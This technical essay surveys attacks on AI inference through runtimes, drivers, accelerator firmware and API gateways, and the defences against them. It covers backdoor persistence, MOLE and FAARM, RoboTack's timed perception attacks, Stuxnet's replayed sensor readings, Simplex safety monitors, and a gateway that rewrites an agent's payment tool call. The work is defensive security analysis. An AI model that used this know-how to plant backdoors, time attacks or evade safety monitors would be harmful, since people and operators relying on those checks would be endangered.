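Retraining on trusted software removes whatever these attacks put in the weights, provided the operator starts from fresh weights and not from a saved copy of the compromised model. The marked picture may still be in the dataset, but without amplification, an attack with one such sample succeeded at most 3.2 percent of the time in the main experiments. Retraining would not help if 10 percent of the data were poisoned. At that rate, without help from the runtime, BadNet succeeded 69 percent of the time on CIFAR-10 and WaNet 98 percent.

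Retraining a large language model may be too expensive, so an operator would probably prefer to fine-tune it, which means training the existing model a little further on clean data. Fine-tuning is less reliable at removing the backdoor because clean examples don't contain the trigger. If the model already handles those examples well, their gradients are small and may barely change the weights that implement the backdoor.

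Rahaman and colleagues tested the amplified WaNet backdoor against fine-pruning, which removes neurons that stay inactive on clean pictures and then fine-tunes the model. The backdoor still worked 98 percent of the time. They did not test it against ordinary fine-tuning.

They did test whether the stolen training settings survived fine-tuning. The bits hidden in the weights survived without error, and also survived the removal of up to half the weights. The fine-tuning lasted 200 epochs (complete passes through the data) according to the main text, but 200 steps, which is usually far less training, according to the detailed results. The code words were intact after five epochs and began to fade at ten.

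All of this assumes that the cleaning runs on uncompromised software. If the malicious extension is still in the runtime, it can put the payload back when fine-tuning ends. Rahaman and colleagues consider fine-tuning on isolated hardware unrealistic for standard deployments, because companies run training as one continuous pipeline. That seems too pessimistic for operators who already suspect an attack, since a short run on a separate machine costs much less than retraining, but operators who suspect nothing have little reason to pay for one.

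## Compromised drivers and accelerator firmware

An operator who suspects tampering can reinstall the application, the runtime and every extension, and retrain the model on a clean machine. These steps leave the driver and the accelerator's firmware in place on the original machine, where every program that uses the accelerator depends on both.

An attacker who controls the driver gets the operating system's privileges and can reach the data of every application that uses the chip, but has no labels showing which bytes hold the picture or the logits.

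### How a driver connects a program to the chip

Programs and accelerators usually refer to memory by virtual addresses. A page table translates these addresses into physical locations, often in blocks of 4,096 bytes called pages. The tensor for the stop sign takes up 602,112 bytes, or 147 such pages, so the accelerator needs 147 page table entries to read the picture.

*Speed Kills*, Danduri's talk about the small neural processors in embedded devices, traces this process through NXP's software. The driver builds the page table and writes its location into the chip's registers. When an application supplies a picture, the driver adds entries for it. A malicious driver could point those entries to pages that hold a different picture. The chip would then classify that picture, while the application's own tensor would stay intact and match its logs. Redirecting a single page of weights would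 replace up to 1,024 four-byte weights.

The driver also submits work to the chip. The runtime writes commands into memory shared by the application, the driver and the chip, then calls the driver to start them. Each command specifies an operation, the addresses of its data and the address where the result should go. A malicious driver could change an address, drop a command, or delay one until its result was too late to use.

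Many accelerators also need firmware when they start, and the driver typically copies it from a file on the host's disk to the chip's control processor. If nothing verifies this file, anyone who can replace it can choose the code that schedules all later work. Security software on the host would probably not detect the new code, because that code runs on a different processor.

### MOLE

An attacker who controls the operating system can normally read an application's tensors without modifying the firmware. Compromised firmware becomes more useful to the attacker when the machine has a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-protected area whose memory the operating system and other software outside it cannot read or change.

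*MOLE* (Lu, Deng et al., 2025) broke such protection on Arm's Mali GPUs, which are common in Android phones. The attack targeted designs that keep the trusted computing base small by leaving most of the driver outside the protected area. In these designs, data passes through the driver encrypted, and the TEE decrypts it only into memory that the operating system can't reach, where the GPU processes it. The data should therefore always be either encrypted or isolated.

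These designs treat the GPU as one trusted unit, but a Mali GPU contains a microcontroller that schedules tasks and allocates resources. The untrusted driver loads the microcontroller's firmware. Lu and colleagues changed this firmware so that it wrote a recognisable number to ordinary memory when the GPU reset. The changed firmware ran, which showed that the GPU was not verifying it. It was also able to write the number to memory that the TEE was supposed to protect.

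To steal data, the firmware also has to act at the right moment. The microcontroller receives one signal when an application submits a task and another when the task finishes. Lu and colleagues attached their code to the first signal so it could wait for the TEE to decrypt the data and then read it directly.

Hasan (2025), who proposes a defence in *FAARM*, reports that the MOLE attack steals data at more than 40 megabytes a second. Copying the stop-sign tensor 30 times a second would require only about 18 megabytes a second. Hasan also reports that the attack can alter inference results, for example by flipping a classification, with a negligible slowdown.

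MOLE's attacker needs kernel privileges, the operating system's own level of access, to load the firmware. An attacker can gain them by exploiting a flaw in the driver. GitHub's *Bypassing MTE with CVE-2025-0072* describes such a flaw in the Mali driver, which let an attacker run code in the kernel even when a hardware defence against memory errors was switched on.

Attackers could also use the supply chain. Arm gives the firmware to manufacturers as closed-source binaries under confidentiality agreements, and the manufacturers pass it on to developers and users. According to Lu and colleagues, some manufacturers put their copies on GitHub, where an attacker could lure developers to a fake one. A developer who installed the fake would load the attacker's firmware without any break-in. Because the source is closed, outsiders have no practical way to audit even the genuine version.

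Other manufacturers' chips are harder to attack this way. NVIDIA's GPUs have a separate secure processor that verifies firmware, though Lu and colleagues note that the company has released few details about it. AMD publishes documentation for its scheduler but doesn't allow modified firmware.

### Checking the firmware before secure tasks run

FAARM would add a similar check to Mali GPUs. On Arm chips, applications run at the lowest privilege level, the operating system and its drivers run above them, and a small program called the secure monitor runs at the highest level. FAARM would give the secure monitor control over loading firmware.

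The manufacturer signs each firmware file together with a manifest that includes the file's version number. The driver passes this bundle to the monitor, which computes the file's hash, checks the signature against a public key stored on the device and compares the version with a stored counter. If the checks pass, the monitor writes the firmware to the microcontroller's memory, locks that memory and updates the counter. Secure tasks cannot start until these steps are complete. Hasan designed this sequence to stop three attacks.

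**Substitution.** The attacker replaces the firmware file with a malicious one, as in MOLE. The signature no longer matches, so the monitor rejects it.

An attacker could wait until the monitor has approved genuine firmware, then overwrite it before it runs. The lock prevents this once the firmware is in place, but the paper's pseudocode hashes the file before writing it to protected memory. If the driver can still change the original file, code on another processor core could alter it between those two steps. Copying the file to protected memory before checking it would close this gap.

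In a rollback attack, the attacker installs an old firmware version that the manufacturer signed but that has a known flaw. The monitor rejects it because its version number isn't higher than the counter. Taken literally, this rule would also reject the current firmware at the next startup, when its version number would equal the counter. A working product would have to accept equal numbers.

The hash and signature check took 1.34 milliseconds on average and the lock took 0.22, for a total of 1.56. Hasan compares this with GPU start-up times of more than 100 milliseconds. These measurements come from an emulation in Google Colab, a cloud service for running code, with an ordinary file in place of the secure counter. The delay on a phone could be different, but it is unlikely to be a burden because the check runs only when firmware loads.

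The emulation is weaker evidence of security. All 50 substitution attempts and all 50 rollback attempts failed, but this shows only that the program rejects the attacks Hasan designed it to reject. The paper lists the timing attack as blocked but gives no count of attempts. Hasan acknowledges that the design still needs testing on real hardware and that, without a hardware lock, it can't fully prevent tampering while the power is switched off and on.

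A valid signature is also weak evidence of the firmware's quality. LiteLLM's own pipeline signed the malicious release of October 2026, and a manufacturer's signing process could fail in the same way. Genuine firmware can also have flaws. *CVE-2025-58407* (2025) describes one in GPUs from Imagination Technologies that let software in a virtual machine make the firmware read or write memory outside that machine by sending improper commands. FAARM would approve such firmware if the manufacturer had signed it, although the paper claims that verification also prevents tampering at runtime.

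The component that loads the firmware can also be faulty. AMD's secure processor had a flaw that let a malformed firmware-loading command expose memory contents or cause an error, according to GCVE (2026), a public vulnerability database. Lu and colleagues describe a related dilemma. They put the firmware-related code at about 60,000 lines, compared with 5,000 for a small GPU TEE. Checking only the firmware's signature takes far less code, but the TEE's security would still depend on the firmware it approves.

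### When the accelerator is a confused deputy

A confused deputy is a component with greater access than a program that can trick it into using that access. An attacker who exploits a confused-deputy flaw in an accelerator needs neither kernel privileges nor modified firmware.

On the main processor, each program has its own page table, so the processor can stop one program from reading another's memory. The accelerator in Danduri's talk had a single page table for all programs, and neither the table nor the commands showed which program was allowed to use which entry.

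Suppose a face-recognition program has placed a picture in memory for the accelerator, and a game submits a command to copy the data at that address into the game's own buffer. The operating system would stop the game from reading the picture directly, but the accelerator finds a valid entry in the shared table and makes the copy. In principle, the game could also have the accelerator write a result to the address where the face-recognition program expects its answer, changing that answer without attacking the program itself.

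Danduri says manufacturers chose these designs for speed. They let applications communicate with the accelerator through shared memory to avoid the delay of using the kernel, and they map whole regions of memory at once. The attacker can write a malicious application or take over a legitimate one. In Danduri's demonstration, corrupting four bytes of an application's memory was enough.

In *Speed Kills*, Danduri and Machiry (2026) later examined how common the problem is. They built a tool that combines a language model with program analysis to work out how an accelerator handles memory. They applied it to accelerators from Google, NVIDIA, Hailo, Texas Instruments, NXP, AWS and Rockchip, and found the attack feasible on six of the seven. They estimate that the flaw leaves more than 128 chip designs and 100 million devices vulnerable.

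The manufacturers acknowledged the findings, and the flaw received the vulnerability identifier CVE-2025-66425. Danduri suggests that the driver could fix the flaw by inspecting every command before submitting it, but manufacturers might have to open the closed-source code that builds the commands. Another option is for the accelerator to check with the main processor before it accesses memory. Danduri and Machiry tested an on-demand check in a hardware simulator and measured a slowdown of about 15 percent, which would lengthen a 20-millisecond inference to 23 milliseconds. Manufacturers who gave up isolation for speed may be reluctant to accept this slowdown.

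### What NVIDIA's driver flaws permit

NVIDIA regularly fixes flaws in its GPU drivers. It issued updates in January 2026, described in AhnLab's *NVIDIA (GPU Display Driver) Product January 2026 Security Update Advisory* (2026), and again in May. TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* lists 14 flaws in the May bulletin, while Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in NVIDIA GPU Display Drivers* (2026) lists 15.

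The most serious flaw, CVE-2026-24187, has a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. It is a use-after-free error, meaning the driver keeps using memory after releasing it. If an attacker can fill that memory with new data first, the driver may act on the attacker's data. According to TechRadar, an attacker could run code, gain privileges, steal data or crash the system. Two other flaws were in the software that divides a GPU among virtual machines, which matters to cloud providers whose customers share a GPU.

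CVE-2026-24190 is closer to the kind of tampering discussed here. It is a flaw in the part of the driver that runs in the Windows or Linux kernel, and a user could exploit it to gain improper access to GPU resources. NVIDIA's description, which MITRE reproduces, lists "data tampering" as a possible consequence. The phrase covers any data, and the description does not show that anyone has used the flaw to change an AI model's answer. The US cybersecurity agency CISA rated the flaw's potential technical impact as "total" but its known exploitation as "none", according to CIRCL's *CVE-2026-24190 (GCVE-0-2026-24190)* (2026), which was last updated in late May.

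Cybersecurity Help rates all 15 flaws as low severity, probably in part because an attacker must already be able to run code on the machine. But a malicious package or runtime extension already runs there with the user's ordinary rights. It could use a driver flaw to reach the kernel and then other users' data.

Attackers have exploited flaws at this depth. *PhantomMap*, by Hu, Tang and colleagues, cites Operation Triangulation, a spyware campaign against iPhones, as a real case of attackers exploiting GPU-side weaknesses. CISA has also confirmed attacks through a flaw in server management controllers, small computers that administrators use to control a server remotely. It added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities in June 2025, according to Cyber Security News (2026). Neither case is known to have involved altered AI outputs.

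### Whether attackers at this depth are too blind

An attacker who sees only addresses and bytes can still ruin a model's accuracy. In GPUBreach, researchers used Rowhammer to corrupt a GPU's page tables, then changed a single branch in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix arithmetic. SecHub's *GPUBreach exploit uses GPU memory bit-flips to achieve full system takeover* quotes their report that this reduced accuracy from 80 percent to 0, for example. The change did not give them control over particular decisions, but that was because of what they chose to alter. The same attack let them read and write anything in the GPU's memory.

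A demonstration in October 2026 is stronger evidence against the claim. Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, a report from CNN, describes how the security company Eclypsium changed a language model's weights in the memory of an NVIDIA computing platform. One altered model gave a much higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another case, the model told a user with chest pain to stay home instead of going to hospital.

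Eclypsium describes an attack that can start from a data processing unit (DPU), without touching the framework or runtime. A DPU is a separate computer that handles networking and other tasks for a server and can access the server's memory. In the talk *bootkit in front of a bootkit*, Eclypsium researcher Lyakhov describes one way to take over a DPU, by bypassing the check on its startup software.

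The attack takes less than a minute, but the attacker generally needs network access to the DPU or the server's management controller, and the operator must have switched off certain protections. NVIDIA replied that the scenarios were not new to the industry and that strong memory protections can block the attack. The two answers show that an attacker can target a subject from below the application, but they don't show how reliably the method works or how much it changes the model's other answers.

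An attacker can find the right bytes by studying a copy of the victim's system. For example, an attacker who buys the same model of car can feed it known pictures and record which buffers and commands pass through the driver. Such recordings are practical, since Park and Lin (2023) developed a legitimate system that records a mobile GPU's workload while most of the GPU software runs on a cloud server. The driver's own records can also help the attacker. CODE BLUE's *Dancing with Exynos Coprocessor* describes a Samsung driver that keeps a session for each program that opens it, with a queue containing the input and output buffers.

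The stop-sign classifier's 43 logits take up 172 bytes. If "right of way" is the twelfth answer, its score is in bytes 45 to 48 in every car that runs that model. A malicious driver could add 5 to that score after the chip finishes and before the application reads the result. It could also inspect the picture first and act only when a trigger is present. Malicious firmware would have less computing power because it runs on a small control processor, but it could check a few pixels or perhaps schedule an extra task on the GPU.

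Large language model services are harder targets. Their software processes many users' requests together and reuses memory as requests finish, so one person's data has no fixed location. The weights change less often, but the attacker has to know which ones to alter. The attacker can work that out in advance if the weights are public, and could try to copy them from memory first if they are secret. Copying a model with 7 billion two-byte weights, or 14 gigabytes, would take about six minutes at the 40 megabytes a second that Hasan gives for MOLE, not counting the time needed to send the copy out of the building unnoticed.

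## When the system controls physical equipment

A wrong answer from a model does no physical damage by itself. If malicious code raises one logit so that a car's model reports "clear road" instead of "pedestrian", the car still has other sensors, a record of what it saw a moment earlier, and perhaps a separate system that can brake. The argument that tampering leads to physical harm needs four premises:

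1. The altered value reaches a decision about what the machine does.
2. Other sensors and filters do not mask the change.
3. The change comes at a moment when a wrong decision is dangerous.
4. No independent safeguard intervenes in time.

The argument fails for any machine in which one of these assumptions is false. Experiments on vehicles suggest that someone who already controls the software can fairly easily get a false value into a decision. Whether a safeguard intervenes depends mostly on how engineers built the machine.

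### Getting a false value into a decision

In the simplest machines, the model's output goes almost straight to the motors. Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, measured several attacks on a small research vehicle that drives at 1 to 2 metres a second with one camera. A neural network uses each frame to predict a point on the road to aim for, and a controller turns the point's horizontal position into a steering command. The researchers ran ten trials per attack, each with five seconds of normal driving and eight seconds under attack. They assumed the attacker already had access to the vehicle's software, for example by hooking a library.

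Changing the network's output before it reached the motor controller moved the steering value by 0.72 on average. In a short log excerpt from before an attack, the value was about 0.3. The output attack increased processing time by only 2.1 percent and barely changed the frame rate. Altering the input was less effective and much more conspicuous. An attack that searched for harmful pixel changes while the vehicle was driving moved the steering value by 0.42, but it increased processing time by 3,360 percent and cut the frame rate by more than two thirds.

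Dropping or delaying frames cut the frame rate by about 75 percent and changed the steering by less than 0.1. That result may not hold for faster vehicles. At a quarter of the normal 30 frames a second, the vehicle gets a new picture every 0.13 seconds. At 1.5 metres a second, it moves about 20 centimetres in that time, but a car on a motorway at 30 metres a second would move 4 metres.

The vehicle had built-in limits on its commands. Nguyen and colleagues report that large changes to the output triggered these limits in 1.8 percent of trials. That percentage is hard to get from ten trials per attack, so one can conclude at most that the limits rarely acted.

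### How a self-driving system masks errors

A full self-driving system has more steps between the model and the wheels. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks that fooled the object detector more than 70 percent of the time could still have no effect on how the complete system drove.

Jha, Cui and colleagues designed malware called RoboTack to get past this kind of masking (*ML-driven Malware that Targets AV Safety*, 2020). They tested it on Apollo, the self-driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. Apollo runs a neural network on each camera frame to detect vehicles and pedestrians, and draws a box around each one. It then matches the boxes in the new frame to the objects it has already detected, mainly by how much they overlap. This matching, called object tracking, lets the software estimate each object's direction and speed.

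The detector is imprecise, so the boxes jitter from frame to frame. Apollo smooths them with a Kalman filter, which predicts where an object should be and then corrects the prediction with the new measurement:

new estimate = prediction + k · (measurement − prediction),

where k, between 0 and 1, reflects how far the filter trusts the measurement. The filter assumes that measurement errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, so that errors to the left and right cancel out over time. If the detector misses an object for a frame or two, the filter keeps tracking it from its predictions.

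An attacker can exploit the assumption of zero-mean noise by making every error point the same way. In a simplified filter with k = 0.5 that predicts no movement, ordinary errors of 20 centimetres to either side leave the estimate roughly in place. If malware makes each measurement land 20 centimetres to the right of the latest estimate, the estimate moves 10 centimetres per frame and is a metre off after ten frames, though no measurement is further from the latest estimate than usual. A real Kalman filter also estimates speed, so it may treat the drift as movement and project it forward.

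RoboTack alters pixels so that the detected box shifts by no more than one standard deviation of the detector's normal error, and usually keeps the shift small enough for the software to match the box to the same object. It typically needs 4 to 20 frames to move an object's apparent position onto a false path, and then keeps it there. The malware can also make an object disappear from the detector's output. Jha and colleagues kept these disappearances within the 99th percentile of how long the detector loses objects in normal driving.

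Apollo also used LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, and RoboTack did not alter its data. The LiDAR made the attack harder only where it could detect the object. It detected vehicles at distances where it failed to detect pedestrians. When a pedestrian was far away, the system depended on the camera, so RoboTack had to alter far fewer frames.

### Choosing the moment

The same false reading can be harmless or dangerous depending on how much room the car has left. Jha and colleagues measure this with the safety potential,

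δ = d_safe − d_stop,

where d_safe is the distance the car can travel without hitting anything and d_stop is the distance it needs to stop with comfortable braking.

A car travelling at 45 kilometres an hour (12.5 metres a second) and braking comfortably at 3 metres per second squared has a stopping distance of v²/2a = 12.5²/6, or about 26 metres. If a pedestrian is in its lane 40 metres ahead, δ is 40 − 26 = 14 metres. If malware then hides the pedestrian for 14 camera frames, slightly less than a second at Apollo's 15 frames a second, the car travels almost 12 metres in that time and δ falls to about 2 metres. If the pedestrian were 80 metres away, the same 14 frames would leave a δ of about 42 metres, and the car could stop comfortably once the pedestrian reappeared.

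RoboTack uses a small neural network with three hidden layers to choose when to attack. From the current safety potential, δ, and the relative speed and acceleration of the nearest object, the network predicts what δ will be after an attack lasting k frames. Jha and colleagues trained it on simulated attacks with different starting distances and durations. While the car drives, the malware searches for the smallest k that would bring δ below a threshold. It attacks only if an attack of that length could pass for an ordinary detection failure. The predictions were off by about 1.5 metres on average for pedestrians and 5 metres for vehicles.

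### Results of the simulations

The researchers ran Apollo in LGSVL, a driving simulator, on a virtual street in California. RoboTack led to accidents in 299 of 568 runs, or 52.6 percent. The 568 runs exclude those in which it made the car falsely detect something entering its lane, because there was nothing to hit. Emergency braking occurred in 640 of all 851 runs.

For comparison, random attacks on randomly chosen objects caused emergency braking in 3 of 131 runs and no accidents. These runs used a different scenario with mixed traffic, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing. A better test kept the scenarios and false paths the same but randomized when the attack started and how long it lasted. Accidents fell from 299 to 29 in 568 runs.

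| What the car wrongly believed | Frames altered (median, chosen moment) | Accidents: chosen / random moment | Emergency braking: chosen / random moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead has disappeared | 48 | 31.7% / 4.4% | 53.5% / 11.6% |
| Vehicle ahead is leaving the lane | 65 | 17.3% / 2.8% | 37.3% / 7.3% |
| Crossing pedestrian has disappeared | 14 | 82.6% / 10.4% | 94.4% / 39.4% |
| Crossing pedestrian is leaving the lane | 32 | 84.1% / 3.5% | 97.8% / 6.6% |
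| Parked vehicle is entering the lane | 48 | – | 94.6% / 50% |
| Roadside pedestrian is entering the lane | 24 | – | 78.5% / 48.1% |

Jha and colleagues summarise the success rates as 84.1 percent for pedestrians and 31.7 percent for vehicles, but these are the best results in each group. With the runs combined, the accident rates are about 83 percent for pedestrians and 22 percent for vehicles.

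The researchers counted a run as an accident if δ fell below 4 metres, because the simulator stopped whenever the car came within 4 metres of an object. In the example above, δ falls to about 2 metres while the pedestrian is still 28 metres away, and a car that braked hard could stop in less than half that distance. Some of the 299 accidents may therefore have been near misses. Apollo attempted emergency braking in every run counted as an accident, which suggests that this safeguard often acted too late.

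These were simulations of 2020 software, and current systems may track and combine sensor data differently. The attacker also knew Apollo's source code. RoboTack assumes that the attacker taps the cable between the camera and the driving software, and that the network carrying brake and steering commands is protected. The results therefore show what false inputs can do, but they don't demonstrate an attack through a compromised runtime.

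The attack might be easier from inside the runtime. Jha and colleagues note that an attacker with access to the driving software could move the detected box directly, without searching for the right pixels. RoboTack also estimated distances and speeds from camera images alone, and an extension that runs the camera's network would receive the same images. The researchers did not test such an attack.

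### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, is the main real-world precedent. It targeted the controllers of uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. It involved no neural network, but it is relevant because it tampered with the software between the engineers and the machinery.

The controllers were small industrial computers that ran motors and valves. Engineers programmed them from Windows computers using Siemens's Step 7 software, which communicated with the controllers through a single library file. According to the *W32.Stuxnet Dossier*, an analysis by the security company Symantec, the worm renamed this file and replaced it with its own version. CISA's *Primary Stuxnet Advisory* confirms that the malicious file had the same name as the genuine one. The replacement passed calls to 93 of the original's 109 functions through to the original file and intercepted calls to the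 other 16, including those that read and wrote the controller's code. When an engineer tried to view an infected block of code, the library returned a clean copy.

On one type of controller, the worm changed the centrifuges' speed. It first recorded about 13 days of normal operation, at frequencies between 807 and 1,210 hertz. It then raised the frequency to 1,410 hertz for 15 minutes. About 27 days later, it spent 50 minutes reducing the frequency to 2 hertz and bringing it back up to 1,064. During the sabotage, the library played earlier readings back to the monitoring software.

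Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, disputes that the speed attack used recorded readings. He says the malicious code suspended the controller's normal program, so the values in the controller's memory stopped updating and still looked normal. The two accounts may describe different parts of the system, since Symantec's concerns the library on the Windows computer and Langner's concerns the controller. In both accounts, the operators' screens would have shown a constant speed while the centrifuges changed speed.

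An earlier version attacked the plant's protection system. The centrifuges often broke down, so this system isolated faulty ones and released gas through exhaust valves when the pressure rose too high. According to Langner, the malware waited for a specific combination of process conditions, then recorded 21 seconds of sensor readings and replayed them in a loop. The legitimate program kept running, but it received false inputs and its commands had no effect. Meanwhile, the malware closed valves so that gas flowed in but could not get out. Langner thinks it also changed the calibration of the pressure sensors, so the exhaust valve controllers would read any pressure as normal and never open the valves.

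Stuxnet was designed to satisfy all four premises, but how much damage it did is uncertain. Langner points out that nobody outside knows how many controllers it infected, and that the problems inspectors reported in 2009 could have had another cause. The attack also required detailed knowledge of one plant, which someone publishing a malicious package for unknown users would lack.

### Limits on commands

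Engineers can place a simple check between the AI model and the machine to reject any command outside a fixed range. This works if dangerous commands fall outside the range and the attacker can't change the range. The Stuxnet malware commanded motor drives to run at 1,410 hertz, well above the normal range, and got around any limit in the drives by changing their maximum-frequency setting.

A fixed limit also can't stop a command that is dangerous only in context. Driving at 45 kilometres an hour is normal on an empty street and dangerous with a pedestrian 10 metres ahead. A safety envelope handles this by making the limits depend on the situation. For a car, it could require that

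v·T + v²/2a ≤ d,

where v is the speed, T is the time before the brakes act, a is the braking rate and d is the free distance ahead. With a delay of 0.1 seconds and hard braking at 6 metres per second squared, a car at 45 kilometres an hour needs about 14 metres. If only 10 metres are free, the envelope would limit the car to about 37 kilometres an hour.

The envelope is only as reliable as its value for the distance d. If that value comes from the camera network that the attacker controls, the check will approve the dangerous speed.

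### The Simplex architecture

Simplex is a way to use a controller that nobody has proved safe. It combines a high-performance controller, a simpler safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes the safe controller as designed to keep the system stable and safe, possibly with lower performance. The monitor doesn't have to identify why the high-performance controller is misbehaving, so the same design can handle bugs, adversarial inputs and malicious code.

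The monitor has to switch to the safe controller while that controller can still recover. One method is to calculate every position the vehicle could reach within a short time. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022), the safe controller takes over if any of these positions overlaps with an obstacle or with the positions another vehicle could reach. This should remove much of RoboTack's advantage in timing, because the monitor responds to what could happen next, regardless of the AI model's output. The monitor still needs correct information about the obstacles.

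Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built such a system for a small rover. They used a hypervisor, a program that divides one computer into isolated virtual machines. The neural network ran in a virtual machine with an internet connection, while the safety software ran in one that had no internet access and alone controlled the LiDAR and the motors. The safety software included a monitor that measured the distance to obstacles in three directions. As the rover approached an obstacle, the monitor limited its speed to 1.5 metres a second, then to 1, and then stopped it until a person approved a restart.

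To simulate an attack, the researchers doubled the network's output, so it could request 2 metres a second instead of 1. The rover weaved through the corridor, and the monitor repeatedly slowed it near the walls. The rover completed the course without a collision or a safety stop. In a separate test, the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, and the monitor triggered a stop within the 0.1 seconds between LiDAR readings.

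This is good evidence that a separate monitor can contain a faulty speed command, but the attack was easy to contain. The small network ran on the main processor, so the test involved no accelerator or accelerator driver. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that multiplying the output may not count as a proper cyberattack. The monitor also covers only the hazards its designers planned for. It detects nearby surfaces, so it would probably miss the drop at the top of a staircase.

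### Stopping the machine

A safe controller often has the simple job of stopping the machine. This protects people only if stopping is safe and the attacker can't prevent it. A slow rover can stop safely almost anywhere, but a drone can't safely stop its motors in the air, and a car that stops suddenly on a motorway may cause a crash.

An attacker may even want the machine to stop. In RoboTack's simulations, making a parked vehicle appear to enter the lane caused emergency braking in 94.6 percent of runs. Jha and colleagues count this as a hazard because hard braking can injure passengers. An independent monitor might not help, since it is designed to add braking when the main controller fails to brake. It would need the authority to overrule an emergency stop, which engineers may be reluctant to give it.

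The *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* reports that Stuxnet suspended the controllers' watchdog program during its attack on centrifuge speeds. This program ran every 0.1 seconds and could respond immediately to critical readings. If the plant's engineers had used it for emergency shutdown, operators who noticed the problem might have been unable to shut down safely. But the attack left the separate protection system alone, according to Langner, and that system could still isolate centrifuges that broke.

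### How shared software defeats redundancy

Safety engineers often use several channels that do the same job and compare their answers. Suppose each of two channels misses a pedestrian once in 10,000 cases. If the failures are independent, both miss the same pedestrian once in 100 million cases. If one in 20 failures comes from a component the channels share, both fail about once in 200,000 cases, or 500 times as often. Engineers call a failure of several channels from one shared cause a common-cause failure.

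These probabilities aren't useful against an attacker, who decides when the shared component fails. A car might have three cameras and three neural networks, trained separately by different teams, and follow the majority vote. If all three networks run in the same runtime with the same malicious extension, the extension can make the vote unanimous by adding the same amount to the "clear road" logit in each. The car may then treat the agreement as high confidence. Giving each network its own GPU doesn't help if all three GPUs use the same compromised driver.

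The pressure sensors at Natanz had this weakness. Besides the sensors for the exhaust valves, the plant had others that monitored the gas flowing in and out, which would have revealed the blockage and set off an alarm. Langner notes that the attackers could use the same tactic on all the sensors because the sensors used the same products and logic.

Separation while the system is running doesn't fully solve the problem either. On the rover built by Nesti and colleagues, the hypervisor stopped the network's virtual machine from interfering with the safety software. But both virtual machines ran the same versions of Ubuntu Linux and ROS 2, a common set of robotics software, with precompiled programs from the hardware vendors. A backdoor in the shared software could have been in both from the day the researchers installed it. Removing internet access from the safe side would prevent an attacker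 from controlling such a backdoor remotely, but it wouldn't stop a backdoor that acted on a built-in trigger.

A stronger design would put the monitor on a separate processor, with its own distance sensor and a small program that uses neither the AI framework nor the accelerator. Nesti and colleagues argue that LiDAR suits this role because software can measure distances from its data without a learned model. A compromised runtime or GPU driver could not directly alter the monitor's readings. The monitor would probably have less information about its surroundings than the main system, and might brake unnecessarily for a plastic bag. The manufacturer would also have to keep the monitor's updates separate from the main system's, because an attacker who took over a shared update server could replace the software on both processors.

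## When the system runs automated digital processes

A program that pays invoices can't check a compromised model's output against a physical measurement, as a car can with a separate distance sensor. Only another record, such as the supplier's original invoice, can show that an account number is wrong.

Timing also matters less to the attacker. Malware in a car has to wait until the car has little room to stop, but malware that alters payments can act at any hour and easily repeat the attack. Suppose a company's software pays 2,000 invoices a night, averaging €3,000 each. Malicious code that changed every account number would divert €6 million before staff arrived in the morning. Code that changed one in a hundred would divert €60,000 and be much harder to notice.

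People can undo many digital actions. An administrator can restore a database from a backup, and a bank can sometimes recall a transfer, though nobody can take back a leaked password. Recalling a transfer also depends on someone noticing the problem, which is difficult when a false value passes every later check. The bank can correctly confirm that the account exists and that the order came from the company without detecting the false value.

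### An altered payment

Suppose the company uses an AI agent, a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. The model reads an invoice for €18,400 from a supplier whose account number ends in 4417. It then outputs a tool call, a structured message that names a function and its inputs. This tool call is an instruction to pay €18,400 to the account ending in 4417.

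The model runs on a provider's servers, and its answer returns through a gateway, a program that passes messages between applications and remote models. Malicious code in the gateway changes the account number from 4417 to 9082, an account the attacker controls. The application receives a well-formed tool call and makes the payment.

| Record | Account number it shows |
|---|---|
| Supplier's invoice | 4417 |
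| Provider's log of the model's answer | 4417 |
| Gateway's log | Whatever the attacker chooses |
| Application's log of the model's answer | 9082 |
| Bank's record of the payment | 9082 |

The application logs 9082 as the model's own output because that is what it received. Applications commonly resend the whole conversation with each request, so the model's next input attributes 9082 to the model. If someone asks for a summary of the night's payments, the model will probably report 9082 as its own choice. A careful attacker would change 9082 back to 4417 on its way to the model and alter the summary as well. Otherwise, the provider could find the mismatch in its logs, where the model writes 4417 in one answer and the next request attributes 9082 to it.

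An audit of the model would find nothing wrong, because the weights are intact and sending the same invoice directly to the provider gives 4417. Language model output is usually partly random, so the auditor may attribute the payment to a rare model error. The company might then replace the model and keep the compromised gateway.

If the model runs on the company's own server, a malicious runtime extension could do the same thing by raising the logits of the false digits. The company would have no provider's log to compare against, and the rest of the model's answer would tend to agree with the false digits.

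### Gateways that tamper in the field

A gateway sits between an application and a remote accelerator, much as a runtime extension sits between an application and an accelerator inside one machine. Encryption doesn't protect traffic from the gateway. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that the gateway ends the application's encrypted session and opens a separate one to the provider. The application can't tell whether it received the provider's response or a substitute.

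An attacker can run a gateway or take over a legitimate one, as attackers did by hijacking LiteLLM releases. Researchers have caught gateways altering responses in real use, but nobody has publicly confirmed that runtime extensions have done the same. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 paid gateways, bought through online shops such as Taobao, and 400 free ones from public communities. One paid and eight free gateways, about 2 percent of the total, inserted malicious code into responses. Seventeen used Amazon cloud credentials that the researchers had planted, and one took cryptocurrency from a planted wallet.

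According to the blog post *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, a gateway counted toward the nine only if it rewrote a tool call into a command or software dependency that the attacker controlled. A gateway that changed only an account number might not have qualified. The sample also left out enterprise and invitation-only services, according to the post, so the 2 percent may not apply to the gateways that large companies use.

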